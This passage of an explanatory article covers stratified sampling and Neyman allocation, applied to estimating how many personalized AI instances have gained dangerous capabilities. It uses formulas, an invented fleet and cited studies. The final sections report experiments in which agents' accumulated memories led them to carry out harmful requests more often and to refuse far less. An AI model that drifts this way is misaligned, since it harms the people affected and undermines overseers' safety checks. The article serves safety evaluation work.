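# Stratified Sampling and Neyman Allocation for Testing Personalized AI Instances

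## Testing a sample of personalized AI instances

Stratified sampling is a survey technique that divides a population into non-overlapping groups, draws a random sample from every group, and combines the results, weighting each group by its size. If the members of a group resemble one another more than they resemble the rest of the population, the combined estimate is usually more precise than one from an undivided sample of the same size. Neyman allocation, which goes back to a 1934 paper by Jerzy Neyman, is a rule for deciding how many members of each group to sample.

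Pollsters use stratified sampling on voters. The same method can estimate what share of an AI system's copies, after changing in use, have passed a fixed level of skill at something dangerous, such as breaking into computer networks. Developers usually test a model for such skills once, before release. That would be enough if every copy stayed the same, but copies of a system that learns change with use, and testing all of them is seldom practical. At one hour of computing per test, testing 100,000 copies takes 100,000 hours of computing per round, and the copies keep changing in the meantime.

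### How copies of one model come to differ

*Toward User-Conditioned Evaluation of Personal LLM Agents under Temporal Interventions* (Qian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a personal agent as having five parts: a core model, external tools, a memory of the user, learned skills, and safety or policy constraints. Each part can change without the others, so two customers may run the same model weights (the numbers that training sets) and still have different systems.

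Memory is the most familiar source of difference between instances. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes memory stored outside the model, in text records or searchable databases, from memory in its weights and running state. It also distinguishes facts about the user, such as goals and preferences, from the agent's record of its own work. This record probably matters more for capability, because an agent can distil its past attempts into skills, which are written procedures that it reuses on later tasks. An assistant that has spent a year on network administration could therefore hold many working procedures that the newly released model lacked.

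An adapter changes the model itself by adding a small set of weights, often less than 1% of the total, which a developer or customer trains while the original weights stay frozen. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained adapters for four small open models on five harmless datasets, then asked the resulting models 1,840 unsafe questions. Accuracy on the trained task rose in almost every case. The share of harmful answers generally rose during the first two passes through the training data and fell later. By the end, the two largest models gave harmful answers about as often as before training, the smallest gave more and the other gave fewer. Part of the change came from the measurement, because models trained to give one-letter answers also gave them to the safety questions, and the automated judge marked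 many of these as unsafe. These laboratory results cover refusals and harmful content, so they are weak evidence about dangerous skills in customers' adapters, but they show that training on harmless data does not guarantee unchanged behaviour.

Qian and colleagues argue, without measuring it, that an agent certified before an update may become unsafe once it acquires a skill or accumulates sensitive memory. The evidence on whether agents drift with use needs separate treatment. An agent's state can change even while nobody is using it, so any test result for such a system needs a date. In *Safe Personal RSI*, the Kicker Research Team (2026) deleted an itinerary entry from a test assistant's memory and left the assistant idle for eleven minutes. An entry reappeared because the software could still extract it from the source messages and conversation history.

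### The terms

An *instance* is one deployed copy of an AI system together with the memory, skills or adapter that belongs to a particular user or tenant. For example, one person's assistant with a year of stored conversations is an instance. A *tenant* is an organization whose users share one account or workspace with the provider, such as a law firm with 300 staff on a single subscription. A tenant can have many instances.

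A *threshold* is a score on a fixed test, such as 30 out of 50 network-intrusion tasks, that the evaluator chooses before running the test. *Exceedance* means scoring above the threshold, so an instance that solves 34 tasks exceeds it and one that solves 30 does not. The *exceedance rate*, p, is the share of instances in a group or in the whole fleet that exceed the threshold. If 12 of 400 instances exceed it, p is 3%.

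Whether an instance exceeds the threshold depends on the test as well as on the instance. Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper on inferring capability from scores, that a score shifts systematically with the phrasing of the questions, with settings such as sampling temperature (which controls how random the output is), and with the surrounding context. Stored memory reaches the model as context, so shifts caused by context are partly what a fleet test is meant to detect. The evaluator has to use the same wording, settings and number of attempts for every instance, or a difference between two instances' scores may come only from differences in the test. Instances close to the threshold will still exceed it on some runs and fall short on others. The calculations below ignore this variation and treat each instance as either exceeding the threshold or not.

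The *sampling frame* is the list of instances from which the evaluator draws the sample, so an instance missing from the list can never be sampled. Such lists already exist within single tenants. Microsoft's admin guide to Copilot Tuning, a service that tunes models on an organization's own documents, describes a portal that lists all of a tenant's tuned agents. A provider would need a similar list covering all its tenants, with usage records attached.

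A *stratum* is one of the non-overlapping groups into which the evaluator divides the frame, for example all instances that mainly handle chemistry questions. The *sampling weight* is the number of instances that one tested instance stands for. If the evaluator tests 140 of the 7,000 instances in a stratum (a sampling fraction of 2%), the weight is 7,000/140 = 50. If the evaluator finds seven exceedances among the 140, the estimated total for the stratum is 7 × 50 = 350.

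### One adapter, 5,000 employees

The share of the fleet that exceeds the threshold has at least three possible values, depending on whether one counts instances, users or messages. Suppose a provider has 10,000 instances. Of these, 9,999 are personal assistants, each with one user who sends 10 messages a day. The other is an adapter without personal memories, shared by 5,000 employees of one tenant who each send 20 messages a day. Only the adapter exceeds the threshold.

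- Per instance, the rate is 1/10,000, or 0.01%.
- Per user, it is 5,000/14,999, or 33%.
- Per interaction, it is 100,000/199,990, or 50%.

Let yᵢ be 1 if instance i exceeds and 0 if it does not. Let uᵢ be its number of users, mᵢ its number of interactions, and N the number of instances. The three rates are Σyᵢ/N, Σuᵢyᵢ/Σuᵢ and Σmᵢyᵢ/Σmᵢ, which weight the same outcomes differently.

The size of the adapter's audience is realistic. Microsoft's guide limits Copilot Tuning, during its public preview, to tenants with at least 5,000 Copilot licences. (The licence count is an upper limit on the audience of any one agent, since the people who tune an agent choose which colleagues may use it.)

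The three rates suit different decisions. A provider needs the first to know how many configurations it must inspect or repair. The second gives the number of people with access to a strong system. The third gives the share of traffic that passes through such systems, which is much larger than the share that uses the dangerous skill. The figures from here on are per instance. An evaluator who has recorded users and interactions for each tested instance can convert a sample to the other two rates afterwards, though a sample that is precise for one rate can be very imprecise for another. In the example, a random sample of 1,000 instances has a 90% chance of missing the adapter, in which case the estimates of all three rates are zero.

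The sampling unit also has to stay fixed. If the provider gave each of the 5,000 employees a personal memory on top of the shared adapter, the frame would grow by 4,999 entries. If all the new entries exceeded, the per-instance rate would jump from 0.01% to about 33%, even though what anyone could do with the system would hardly change.

### What providers and researchers test now

As of autumn 2026, no published scheme appears to sample user or tenant instances and test them for capabilities, though several practices come close.

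Some providers test every customized model. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* covers GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini models that customers have fine-tuned, meaning trained further on their own data. After training, an automated system simulates a conversation with the model and scores it for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm. Customers cannot deploy a model that scores above the limit, and they cannot change the limit. The test runs in the customer's private workspace, and the service keeps only the verdict, deployable or not. This closely resembles an exceedance test, because it compares each model with a fixed threshold and returns a yes or no. However, it tests all such models rather than a sample, and it looks for harmful content, not dangerous capabilities. It also runs only once, at the end of training, so it misses anything an instance learns later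 through memory or skills.

OpenAI's *Safety checks* likewise refers to checks on "all fine-tuned models". According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, the company is winding the platform down and has closed it to new users, but existing tuned models stay available until their base models retire. OpenAI also sorts requests to GPT-5 and later models by risk and can cut off an organization that repeatedly reaches high levels. This detects risky requests but doesn't estimate what an instance could do if someone asked. Microsoft's *Copilot Tuning responsible AI FAQ* recommends that customers themselves check whether a tuned agent is effective and appropriate for its task.

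The Kicker team, which develops a personal health assistant, tests proposed edits to the assistant's instructions on 16 cases with synthetic accounts before adopting them, and holds out 13 more cases. In trials with two deliberately risky edits, the procedure rejected 20 of 21 attempts. The team writes that the procedure "supplies no statistical safety guarantee". It also tests only a version of the instructions, not the copies that real users have shaped.

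Four papers apply Neyman's rule to AI evaluation, but they sample things other than personalized instances. *TS-Neyman* (2026) samples test examples for one fixed model. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) selects benchmark questions, *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) allocates repeated runs of one model on a fixed benchmark, and *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) chooses which model outputs people should check. These papers are good evidence on how the rule behaves with yes-or-no results and a tight budget, but they contain no evidence on how much the instances in a fleet differ.

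The work of Qian and colleagues is the closest in subject, though not in method. They want evaluators to apply the same change, such as a new version of an external tool, to agents with different accumulated states. In their example, a light user's agent recovers after one failed call, while a power user's agent, full of outdated notes and report-writing skills, breaks in several unrelated tasks. None of the 15 public benchmark protocols they checked met all four of their conditions: an explicit change, a state that persists through it, a measured effect on some other part of the agent, and variation between users. Their proposal uses profiles constructed by researchers, which can show that user state matters but not how many real instances are in each state. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) suggests tracking safety degradation across user groups and notes that standardized measures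 did not yet exist.

Since nobody seems to have published exceedance rates for a real fleet, a worked example has to make them up.

### An invented fleet and a simple random sample

The example fleet has 100,000 instances, divided into four strata by interaction volume. All the numbers are invented, including the exceedance rates, which rise steeply with use because grouping by volume helps most in that situation. The last two columns give the average result of testing 1,000 instances drawn at random from the whole fleet.

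| Stratum | Instances | Exceedance rate | Exceedances | Expected tests | Expected exceedances found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 70,000 | 0.1% | 70 | 700 | 0.7 |
| Moderate | 22,000 | 1% | 220 | 220 | 2.2 |
| Heavy | 7,000 | 5% | 350 | 70 | 3.5 |
| Extreme | 1,000 | 30% | 300 | 10 | 3.0 |
| Fleet | 100,000 | 0.94% | 940 | 1,000 | 9.4 |

The baseline design is a simple random sample, in which the evaluator ignores the strata and every instance has the same chance of selection. Here that chance is 1%, so each tested instance has a weight of 100. The evaluator estimates p as the number of exceedances found divided by the number of tests, n.

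To see how far this estimate strays from the truth, start with one test. Its outcome is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The square of the outcome is the same as the outcome, so its variance is p − p², or p(1 − p). Averaging n independent outcomes divides the variance by n:

variance = p(1 − p)/n = 0.0094 × 0.9906 / 1,000 = 9.31 × 10⁻⁶

The square root of this is the standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the truth: 0.00305, or 0.31 percentage points. (The draws are not quite independent, because the evaluator never tests the same instance twice. Correcting for that multiplies the variance by about 0.99, which is too little to matter here.)

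An error of 0.31 points is large relative to a rate of 0.94%. The provider could easily draw a sample with 6 exceedances or one with 12, and would report 0.6% or 1.2% accordingly. The error shrinks only with the square root of the number of tests, so reducing it to 0.1 points takes about 8,500 tests.

Most of the tests also go to light instances, which rarely exceed the threshold. They receive 700 of the 1,000 tests on average, and in about half of samples none of those 700 exceeds it. The extreme stratum holds 300 of the fleet's 940 exceedances but gets only about ten tests, perhaps seven in one sample and thirteen in the next. With ten tests, the estimate of that stratum's 30% exceedance rate has a standard error of 14 percentage points.

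## Neyman allocation: dividing the tests among groups

In a simple random sample, chance determines how many tests each stratum receives. Fixing those numbers in advance removes one source of error, and choosing them well reduces the error that remains. In the example fleet, the choice of numbers reduces error about four times as much as the division into strata does.

### The stratified estimate

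Let Nₕ be the number of instances in stratum h, N the number in the whole fleet, and Wₕ = Nₕ/N the stratum's share of the fleet. The evaluator tests nₕ randomly chosen instances in each stratum and notes the share p̂ₕ that exceed the threshold. The estimated exceedance rate of the fleet is

p̂ = Σ Wₕ p̂ₕ

Adding up the sampling weights of the instances that exceeded, and dividing by N, gives the same number.

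This estimate is right on average whatever the nₕ are, as long as every stratum gets at least one test. Neyman (1934) pointed out that this holds without any assumption about the population. The nₕ affect only how widely the estimate scatters around the truth. Its variance is

Var(p̂) = Σ Wₕ² × (1 − nₕ/Nₕ) × Sₕ²/nₕ

where Sₕ² = pₕ(1 − pₕ). (Strictly, Sₕ² is larger by a factor of Nₕ/(Nₕ − 1), which is a difference of 0.1% for a stratum of 1,000.) The last factor is the variance of an ordinary random sample taken inside one stratum. Multiplying an estimate by Wₕ multiplies its variance by Wₕ². The middle factor, the finite-population correction, falls to zero when the evaluator has tested every instance in the stratum and has nothing left to estimate. The variances add up because the evaluator draws each stratum's sample independently.

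Nothing in the formula depends on how much the strata differ from one another. To see where that variation went, take one instance at random from the whole fleet. The variance of its yes-or-no outcome splits into two parts:

p(1 − p) = Σ Wₕ pₕ(1 − pₕ) + Σ Wₕ (pₕ − p)²

In the example fleet, the total variance is 0.00931 = 0.00830 + 0.00101, where the first term is variation inside strata and the second is variation between them. Both contribute to the error of a simple random sample, because its mix of strata changes from one draw to the next. If the evaluator always tests exactly ten extreme instances, and fixes the other strata in the same proportion, the between-stratum part disappears.

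That reduces the variance by only 11%, even though exceedance rates in the fleet range from 0.1% to 30%, because most of the uncertainty is within the strata. Of the extreme instances, 30% exceed the threshold, and the evaluator cannot identify them from the volume records.

### The rule

Nothing obliges the evaluator to test every stratum in proportion to its size. Multiplying out the finite-population correction gives

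Var(p̂) = Σ Wₕ²Sₕ²/nₕ − Σ WₕSₕ²/N

The subtracted sum does not contain nₕ, so the correction changes the precision of the estimate but not the best allocation. That allocation minimizes Σ Wₕ²Sₕ²/nₕ when the nₕ must add up to n.

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality solves this in one step. For any two lists of numbers xₕ and yₕ, (Σ xₕ²)(Σ yₕ²) is at least (Σ xₕyₕ)², and the two are equal only when every xₕ is the same multiple of yₕ. Put xₕ = WₕSₕ/√nₕ and yₕ = √nₕ:

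(Σ Wₕ²Sₕ²/nₕ) × n ≥ (Σ WₕSₕ)²

So no allocation of n tests can bring the sum below (Σ WₕSₕ)²/n. An allocation reaches that floor only if WₕSₕ/nₕ is the same in every stratum, which means that the tests are in proportion to WₕSₕ, or equally to NₕSₕ:

nₕ = n × NₕSₕ / Σ NₖSₖ

Neyman allocation makes the number of tests in each stratum proportional to NₕSₕ. For yes-or-no outcomes, Sₕ is √(pₕ(1 − pₕ)), where pₕ is the stratum's exceedance rate. Applying the formula exactly requires the exceedance rates, which the tests are meant to estimate, so in practice Sₕ has to come from a guess, a pilot or earlier rounds. The calculations here use the true values.

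Neyman derived the rule differently, by splitting the variance into three terms. Only one of them depends on the allocation, and that term is zero when the tests are proportional to NₕSₕ. The Institute for Social Problems in Warsaw had used this principle to adjust its sample in a survey of the Polish working class, because the share of workers varied greatly between districts. Aleksander Chuprov (often spelled Tschuprow), a Russian statistician, had already published the formula in 1923. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Aleksander Aleksandrovich Chuprov*, he derived it from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and Neyman acknowledged his priority in 1952.

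### The example fleet with 1,000 tests

The next table gives the standard deviation within each stratum of the example fleet, that standard deviation multiplied by the stratum's size, and the resulting number of tests.

| Stratum | Instances | Sₕ | NₕSₕ | Tests | Sampling fraction | Sampling weight | Expected exceedances found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 70,000 | 0.032 | 2,212 | 346 | 0.5% | 202 | 0.3 |
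| Moderate | 22,000 | 0.099 | 2,189 | 343 | 1.6% | 64 | 3.4 |
| Heavy | 7,000 | 0.218 | 1,526 | 239 | 3.4% | 29 | 12.0 |
| Extreme | 1,000 | 0.458 | 458 | 72 | 7.2% | 14 | 21.6 |

The evaluator can expect to find about 37 exceedances, against nine or ten in a simple random sample. The raw share, 3.7%, is about four times the true rate, since the design deliberately over-represents busy instances. The weights correct this. Suppose the tests find 0, 3, 12 and 22 exceedances in the four strata. The estimated total is 3 × 64.1 + 12 × 29.3 + 22 × 13.9, or about 850 instances, which is 0.85% of the fleet. (The true figure is 0.94%.)

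Here is how the design compares with three others that use the same number of tests. The variances omit the finite-population correction, which would lower each by about 0.08 × 10⁻⁶.

| Design | Tests (light, moderate, heavy, extreme) | Variance | Standard error, in percentage points | Simple random tests needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | left to chance | 9.31 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.31 | 1,000 |
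| Proportional | 700, 220, 70, 10 | 8.30 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.29 | 1,120 |
| Equal | 250, 250, 250, 250 | 4.89 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.22 | 1,900 |
| Neyman | 346, 343, 239, 72 | 4.08 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.20 | 2,280 |

Allocating tests in proportion to stratum size reduces the variance by 1.01 × 10⁻⁶, and switching from proportional to Neyman allocation reduces it by another 4.23 × 10⁻⁶. The second reduction equals Σ Wₕ(Sₕ − S̄)²/n, where S̄ is the average of the standard deviations weighted by stratum size. It is large only when the standard deviations differ a lot between strata, as they do in this invented fleet. A real fleet whose exceedance rates vary less between strata would gain less from Neyman allocation.

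Equal allocation requires no knowledge of the fleet beyond its strata, yet it comes close to the optimum here. It does well whenever the products NₕSₕ are similar across strata. In this fleet the smaller strata have larger standard deviations, so the differences in size and standard deviation partly cancel.

### Which strata get the tests

The sampling fraction nₕ/Nₕ is proportional to Sₕ alone, so the evaluator tests 7.2% of extreme instances and 0.5% of light ones. The extreme stratum still gets the fewest tests, because it has only 1,000 instances. Spending most of the budget on it would be wrong for estimating a fleet-wide rate, even though its sampling fraction is the highest.

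The tested fraction of a group also rises more slowly than the group's exceedance rate, because Sₕ is close to √pₕ when pₕ is small. Heavy instances exceed the threshold 50 times as often as light ones, so the evaluator tests about seven times as large a fraction of them.

Sₕ falls again once pₕ passes one half. If 99% of the extreme instances exceeded the threshold, their stratum would hold 990 of the fleet's 1,630 exceedances, but Neyman allocation would give it only 16 or 17 tests. A few tests would be enough because nearly all of them would have the same result. When pₕ is between 20% and 80%, Sₕ stays between 0.4 and 0.5, so the evaluator hardly needs to know where in that range the rate lies.

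In about seven samples in ten, none of the 346 tests on light instances will show an exceedance. But each of those tests represents 202 instances, so a single exceedance raises the estimate by 0.2 percentage points, as much as the standard error of the whole design.

Skipping the light stratum and assuming its rate is zero would improve the estimate in this fleet, but no test result could contradict the assumption. Spreading the 1,000 tests over the other three strata would reduce the typical error from 0.20 to about 0.15 points, even after counting the 70 light exceedances that the design can never find. But if the light rate were really 0.5%, every sample would miss 350 exceedances, or 0.35 points. Neyman considered the same shortcut for Polish districts with few workers and thought it unwise as a general rule, because a stratum with a small percentage of workers can still contain as many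 workers in total as one with a large percentage.

### How much a wrong allocation costs

Real evaluators will work with poor guesses of Sₕ, so it matters how quickly precision falls away from the optimum. Wright (2014), in *A Simple Method of Exact Optimal Sample Allocation under Stratification*, a US Census Bureau report, sets out Neyman's three-part split of the variance, and the part that depends on the allocation turns out to be a sum of squares. Dividing by the smallest possible variance, and writing nₕ* for the Neyman numbers, gives

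Var/Var_min = 1 + (1/n) Σ (nₕ − nₕ*)²/nₕ

Small errors in the allocation hardly matter because they enter the variance as squares. If each stratum's number of tests differs from the optimal number by 20% of the tests it received, the variance rises by 4% and the standard error by 2%.

Some cases from the example fleet:

- Moving 50 tests from the light to the moderate stratum raises the variance by 1.5%.
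- An evaluator who believes that 10% of extreme instances exceed, when 30% do, gives that stratum 48 tests instead of 72. The variance rises by 1.2%.
- Equal allocation gives the extreme stratum more than three times its optimal number, and costs 20%.
- Proportional allocation costs 104%. About three quarters of that loss comes from the heavy and extreme strata, which receive 70 and 10 tests instead of 239 and 72.

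Giving a variable stratum too few tests does far more harm than giving it too many, because nₕ is in the denominator of the variance. An evaluator who is unsure how many tests a small stratum needs is therefore better off running too many than too few.

Equal allocation performed similarly in experiments on model evaluation. *TS-Neyman* reports that, on a synthetic population of five strata with sizes from 50,000 down to 1,000 and error rates from 2% up to 35%, an equal split had a mean squared error 36% to 49% higher than Neyman allocation with known standard deviations. In a replay on real online comments, grouped by a classifier's confidence, the error was 1% to 21% higher, depending on the budget.

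However, the variance stays close to its minimum only when the allocation is near the optimum. If the evaluator guesses the rates backwards, with 1% for light and moderate instances and 0.1% for heavy and extreme ones, the allocation becomes 740, 233, 24 and 3. Its variance is 19.4 × 10⁻⁶, twice that of a simple random sample. Neyman warned in 1934 that a wrong adjustment can do worse than proportional sampling, and he advised proportional sampling for surveys whose designers do not yet know which characteristics they will study. That can also be true of a fleet survey, if the evaluator draws one sample and later scores it for several capabilities.

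### Tests that cost different amounts

So far we have assumed that every test takes the same amount of computing and staff time. In practice, testing an instance with a long memory may take more computing, because the model reads more stored text at each step. Some tenants may also require staff time before anyone can test their instances.

Let cₕ be the cost of one test in stratum h, and let the budget be a total cost C instead of a number of tests. The same inequality, now with yₕ = √(cₕnₕ), gives

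nₕ proportional to NₕSₕ/√cₕ

If tests in one stratum cost four times as much, its number of tests relative to the other strata falls by half rather than by three quarters, because the allocation is inversely proportional to the square root of the cost per test.

Suppose a test takes four hours on an extreme instance and one hour on any other, and the budget is 1,000 hours. The formula gives about 323, 320, 223 and 33 tests, with a variance of 4.69 × 10⁻⁶. If the evaluator ignored the difference in test time and kept the original proportions, the budget would cover 285, 282, 197 and 59 tests, and the variance would be 4.95 × 10⁻⁶, about 6% higher. The gap would be larger if the extreme stratum held a larger share of the fleet's variation. It would be small if test times differed by only 20% or 30%, because the formula uses their square roots, which differ by about 10% or 14%.

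### Strata that run out of instances

The formula does not take account of how many instances exist. With a budget of 20,000 tests, it assigns 1,435 to the extreme stratum, which has 1,000 instances. (The problem first appears in this fleet at about 13,900 tests.)

The solution is to test all 1,000 extreme instances, making that group a take-all stratum, and divide the remaining 19,000 tests among the other three strata by the same formula. This gives 7,092 light, 7,017 moderate and 4,891 heavy instances. None of these exceeds its stratum's size, so the procedure stops. At 28,200 tests, the heavy stratum would also be tested in full.

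The extreme stratum now contributes nothing to the error, because the evaluator has tested every instance in it. The finite-population correction also matters at this scale. It lowers the calculated variance from 2.06 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.23 × 10⁻⁷, which gives a standard error of 0.035 percentage points.

With many strata the procedure may need several passes, because the tests left over from an overfilled stratum can overfill another. Wesołowski, Wieczorkowski and Wójciak (2021), in *Optimality of the recursive Neyman allocation*, give an artificial example with 20 strata of 1,000 units each and a budget of 8,000. The first pass overfills two strata, the second pass a third, and the third pass a fourth, which had received only about 480 units in the first pass. Survey statisticians had long used this recursive method, but this paper was the first to prove that it gives the best possible allocation.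 The key step of the proof is that removing overfilled strata can only raise the sampling rate in the rest. A stratum that qualifies as take-all on one pass will therefore still qualify on every later pass, so the evaluator never has to undo a decision.

Evaluators may also want a minimum number of tests per stratum. They need at least two for an unbiased estimate of the variance, because spread can't be measured from a single outcome. *Recursive Neyman Algorithm for Optimum Sample Allocation under Box Constraints* (2023) extends the recursive method to cases with both minimum and maximum numbers of tests.

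### Whole numbers

Neyman's formula seldom gives whole numbers. For the example fleet, it gives 346.5, 342.8, 238.9 and 71.8 tests, which can be rounded. Another method produces whole numbers directly and makes the rule easier to understand than the formula does.

Consider what one more test achieves in a stratum that already has nₕ. The stratum's contribution to the variance of the estimated total falls from Nₕ²Sₕ²/nₕ to Nₕ²Sₕ²/(nₕ + 1), a gain of

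Nₕ²Sₕ²/[nₕ(nₕ + 1)]

The allocation can be built by starting with one test in each stratum, then repeatedly adding a test to the stratum with the largest gain until the budget runs out. Under proportional allocation, for instance, the extreme stratum has ten tests, and an eleventh would gain 210,000/110 = 1,909. The light stratum has 700 tests, and another would gain 4,895,100/490,700, or about 10. An added test therefore gains roughly 190 times as much in the extreme stratum.

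Picking the largest available gain at each step gives the best final allocation here, although the same approach can give poor results in many other problems. It works because the gains within a stratum shrink with each test. The total reduction in variance is the sum of the gains from all the tests, so after the compulsory first test in each stratum, always picking the largest gain makes that sum as large as possible. In the example fleet, this method gives 346, 343, 239 and 72 tests, the same as rounding.

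Rounding can go wrong when the numbers are small. Wright gives the example of a population of 149 units in three strata and a sample of ten. Neyman's formula allocates 4.70, 3.66 and 1.64 units to the strata. The usual method of rounding drops the fractions and gives the leftover units to the strata with the largest fractions, which produces 5, 4 and 1. The best allocation, 4, 4 and 2, has a variance 2.5% lower. Rounding every number up avoids this problem but can add almost one unit per stratum. In the Census Bureau's Service Annual Survey, which has 391 strata, that could mean several hundred extra units. An AI provider who crossed volume, domain and tenant size could easily have as many strata, and several hundred extra tests would be too many for a budget of 1,000.

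With larger samples the difference becomes negligible. Wesołowski and colleagues found that rounded and exact whole-number allocations had practically the same variance in their simulations with 507 and 969 strata.

Wright (2012) noticed in *The Equivalence of Neyman Optimum Allocation for Sampling and Equal Proportions* that the step-by-step method is the same procedure that distributes the 435 seats of the U.S. House of Representatives among the 50 states, with tests in place of seats and NₕSₕ in place of a state's population.

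Assigning tests in order of largest gain also has a practical advantage if the budget may change. Kadane (2005), in *Optimal Dynamic Sample Allocation Among Strata*, looked for a sampling order that gives the smallest variance for the money spent wherever the work stops. The question arose from an audit of a government database, where the strata's variances and relative costs were not too hard to guess. When costs are equal, the order of largest gains has this property. When they are unequal, the evaluator first divides each gain by cₕ. A provider who follows such an order and has to stop after 600 tests still has the best possible 600-test design, if the standard deviations were right.

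### A test on image classifiers

All the gains above come from arithmetic on an invented fleet with known rates. The closest empirical check comes from computer vision and predates the 2026 work on language models. *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (Fogliato, Patil and colleagues, European Conference on Computer Vision, 2024) estimated the accuracy of an image classifier from a small number of labelled images. The units were images and the model never changed, so the results don't show how personalized instances differ. But the outcome was yes or no, and the researchers had to predict Sₕ, as anyone testing a fleet must.

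They tested one version of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on 34 classification tasks. For each image they predicted the probability that the classifier was right, then grouped the images into ten strata by that prediction and calculated Sₕ from the predictions. The next table gives each design's mean squared error divided by that of a simple random sample, so 0.50 means half the error. "Own confidence" means that the predictions came from the classifier itself. "Corrected predictions" are a larger model's predictions, which the researchers adjusted against known labels.

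| Task | Proportional, own confidence | Neyman, own confidence | Proportional, corrected predictions | Neyman, corrected predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Cars | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| PASCAL VOC 2007 | 0.75 | 1.07 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.95 | 1.38 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| DMLab Frames | 1.00 | 1.09 | 0.98 | 1.01 |

When based on the classifier's own confidence, Neyman allocation did worse than simple random sampling on 14 of the 34 tasks and better than proportional allocation on only seven. Proportional allocation was never more than 2% worse than simple random sampling. With the corrected predictions, Neyman allocation did better than proportional allocation on 24 tasks and slightly worse on the other ten.

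Neyman allocation failed on PASCAL VOC because the classifier was often wrong about images on which it was very confident. The formula treated that stratum as nearly uniform and gave it too few labels. A provider could make the same mistake with light instances by assuming that a large stratum has a failure rate of almost zero and then hardly testing it. On DMLab Frames, the predictions barely separated right answers from wrong ones, so the strata resembled each other and no allocation could help.

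The good results with corrected predictions required the true labels of a random half of each dataset, far more than the hundred or so labels the sampling designs were meant to work with. An evaluator with that many test results would already have a good estimate of the exceedance rate. The corrections also helped less when conditions changed. In a separate experiment with wildlife photographs, Fogliato and colleagues corrected the predictions using familiar data and applied them to data from elsewhere. There, Neyman allocation generally did worse than proportional allocation, and often worse than simple random sampling. The researchers recommend proportional allocation as the default, and Neyman allocation as an option when the predictions are well calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the predictions given an 80% chance of being right are right.

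## Grouping instances by interaction volume

As the image-classifier experiments show, strata help only when the variable used to define them predicts the outcome. For a fleet of AI instances, the most obvious predictor is interaction volume, the amount of use an instance has had. An unused instance has no stored experience, so it should still behave like the model its developer tested before release, while a busy instance has had many chances to collect memories and skills.

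There are no published exceedance rates from a real fleet, so the nearest evidence on whether busy and quiet instances differ comes from laboratory experiments in which researchers test one agent as it works through a long series of tasks.

### Attack success after harmless tasks

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, gave agents built on seven language models a series of harmless tasks, then asked them to do harmful things. The models' weights stayed fixed, but the agents' software summarized completed tasks as short lessons or procedures, saved them, and added the three most relevant to the model's prompt during later tasks.

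The next table gives the percentage of harmful test cases in which agents behaved unsafely (the attack success rate) before and after they received this stored experience. The three tests cover harmful requests to an agent that operates a web browser, a wider set of unsafe web tasks, and dangerous instructions in a simulated household.

| Model | Browser (100 cases) | Web tasks (657 cases) | Household (269 cases) |
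|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 → 50 | 56.9 → 63.6 | 21.2 → 29.0 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17 → 23 | 34.6 → 37.7 | 30.1 → 39.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 → 61 | 39.7 → 42.5 | 24.5 → 36.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 → 53 | 45.9 → 51.1 | 25.3 → 28.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 62 → 76 | 51.8 → 54.2 | 20.1 → 27.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 62 → 73 | 56.2 → 58.1 | 20.4 → 29.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 → 77 | 56.6 → 58.4 | 15.6 → 21.2 |

The rate rose in all 21 comparisons, but some of the individual rises could be chance. With 657 cases, the difference between two independent runs has a standard error of almost three points, and four of the seven rises on the web tasks are smaller than that.

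In a second set of runs, the agents stored lessons as they worked, and the researchers repeated the harmful tests every 20 steps in the household runs and every ten in the web runs (a step appears to be one task). The household runs used 269 tasks and the web runs 106. The attack success rate rose sharply in the early steps and then levelled off, and no model returned to its starting level. The longest run used only Qwen3-32B and went past 800 steps, and the model's rate on the web tasks rose from about 52% to a little over 55%. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as a continuing decline in safety, but three points is about one standard error on this test, so the result fits a plateau equally well.

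Agents that retrieved more entries at a time behaved less safely. In the household, agents that retrieved seven or nine entries did consistently worse than those that retrieved one or three, and GPT-4o showed the same pattern on the web tasks. This may explain the plateau. If the software retrieves three entries per step, a few dozen tasks can be enough to fill those three places. Later tasks may supply better entries, but they don't increase the number the model receives at each step.

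A longer prompt can change a model's behaviour regardless of its content, so the researchers ran a control on five of the models. They removed the stored experience and had GPT-4o pad the agent's standing instructions to the same length. On the browser test, attack success stayed within three points of its starting value, whereas with real experience it had risen by 5 to 16 points. On the household test, attack success with padding ranged from 3.3 points below the starting value to 2.2 above. The content of the stored experience therefore caused most of the rise.

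That content was mostly ordinary advice on how to get things done, which the agent then applied to requests it should have refused. An instance's history can also make it more cautious. The researchers added 50 harmful tasks to the history of agents built on four of the models. Attack success kept rising when the memory recorded only successful execution. It rose much less when the memory recorded refusals, though those agents also completed fewer harmless tasks. Two instances with the same volume can therefore drift in different directions, and strata based on volume can't separate them.

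### A collapse at round 60

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) found larger effects in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. They let a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B work through a set of real software problems three times and distil strategies from its attempts. Before this, the agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. With the strategies in its prompt, it refused 54.4%, and attack success rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references, not rules, raised refusals only to 66.9%.

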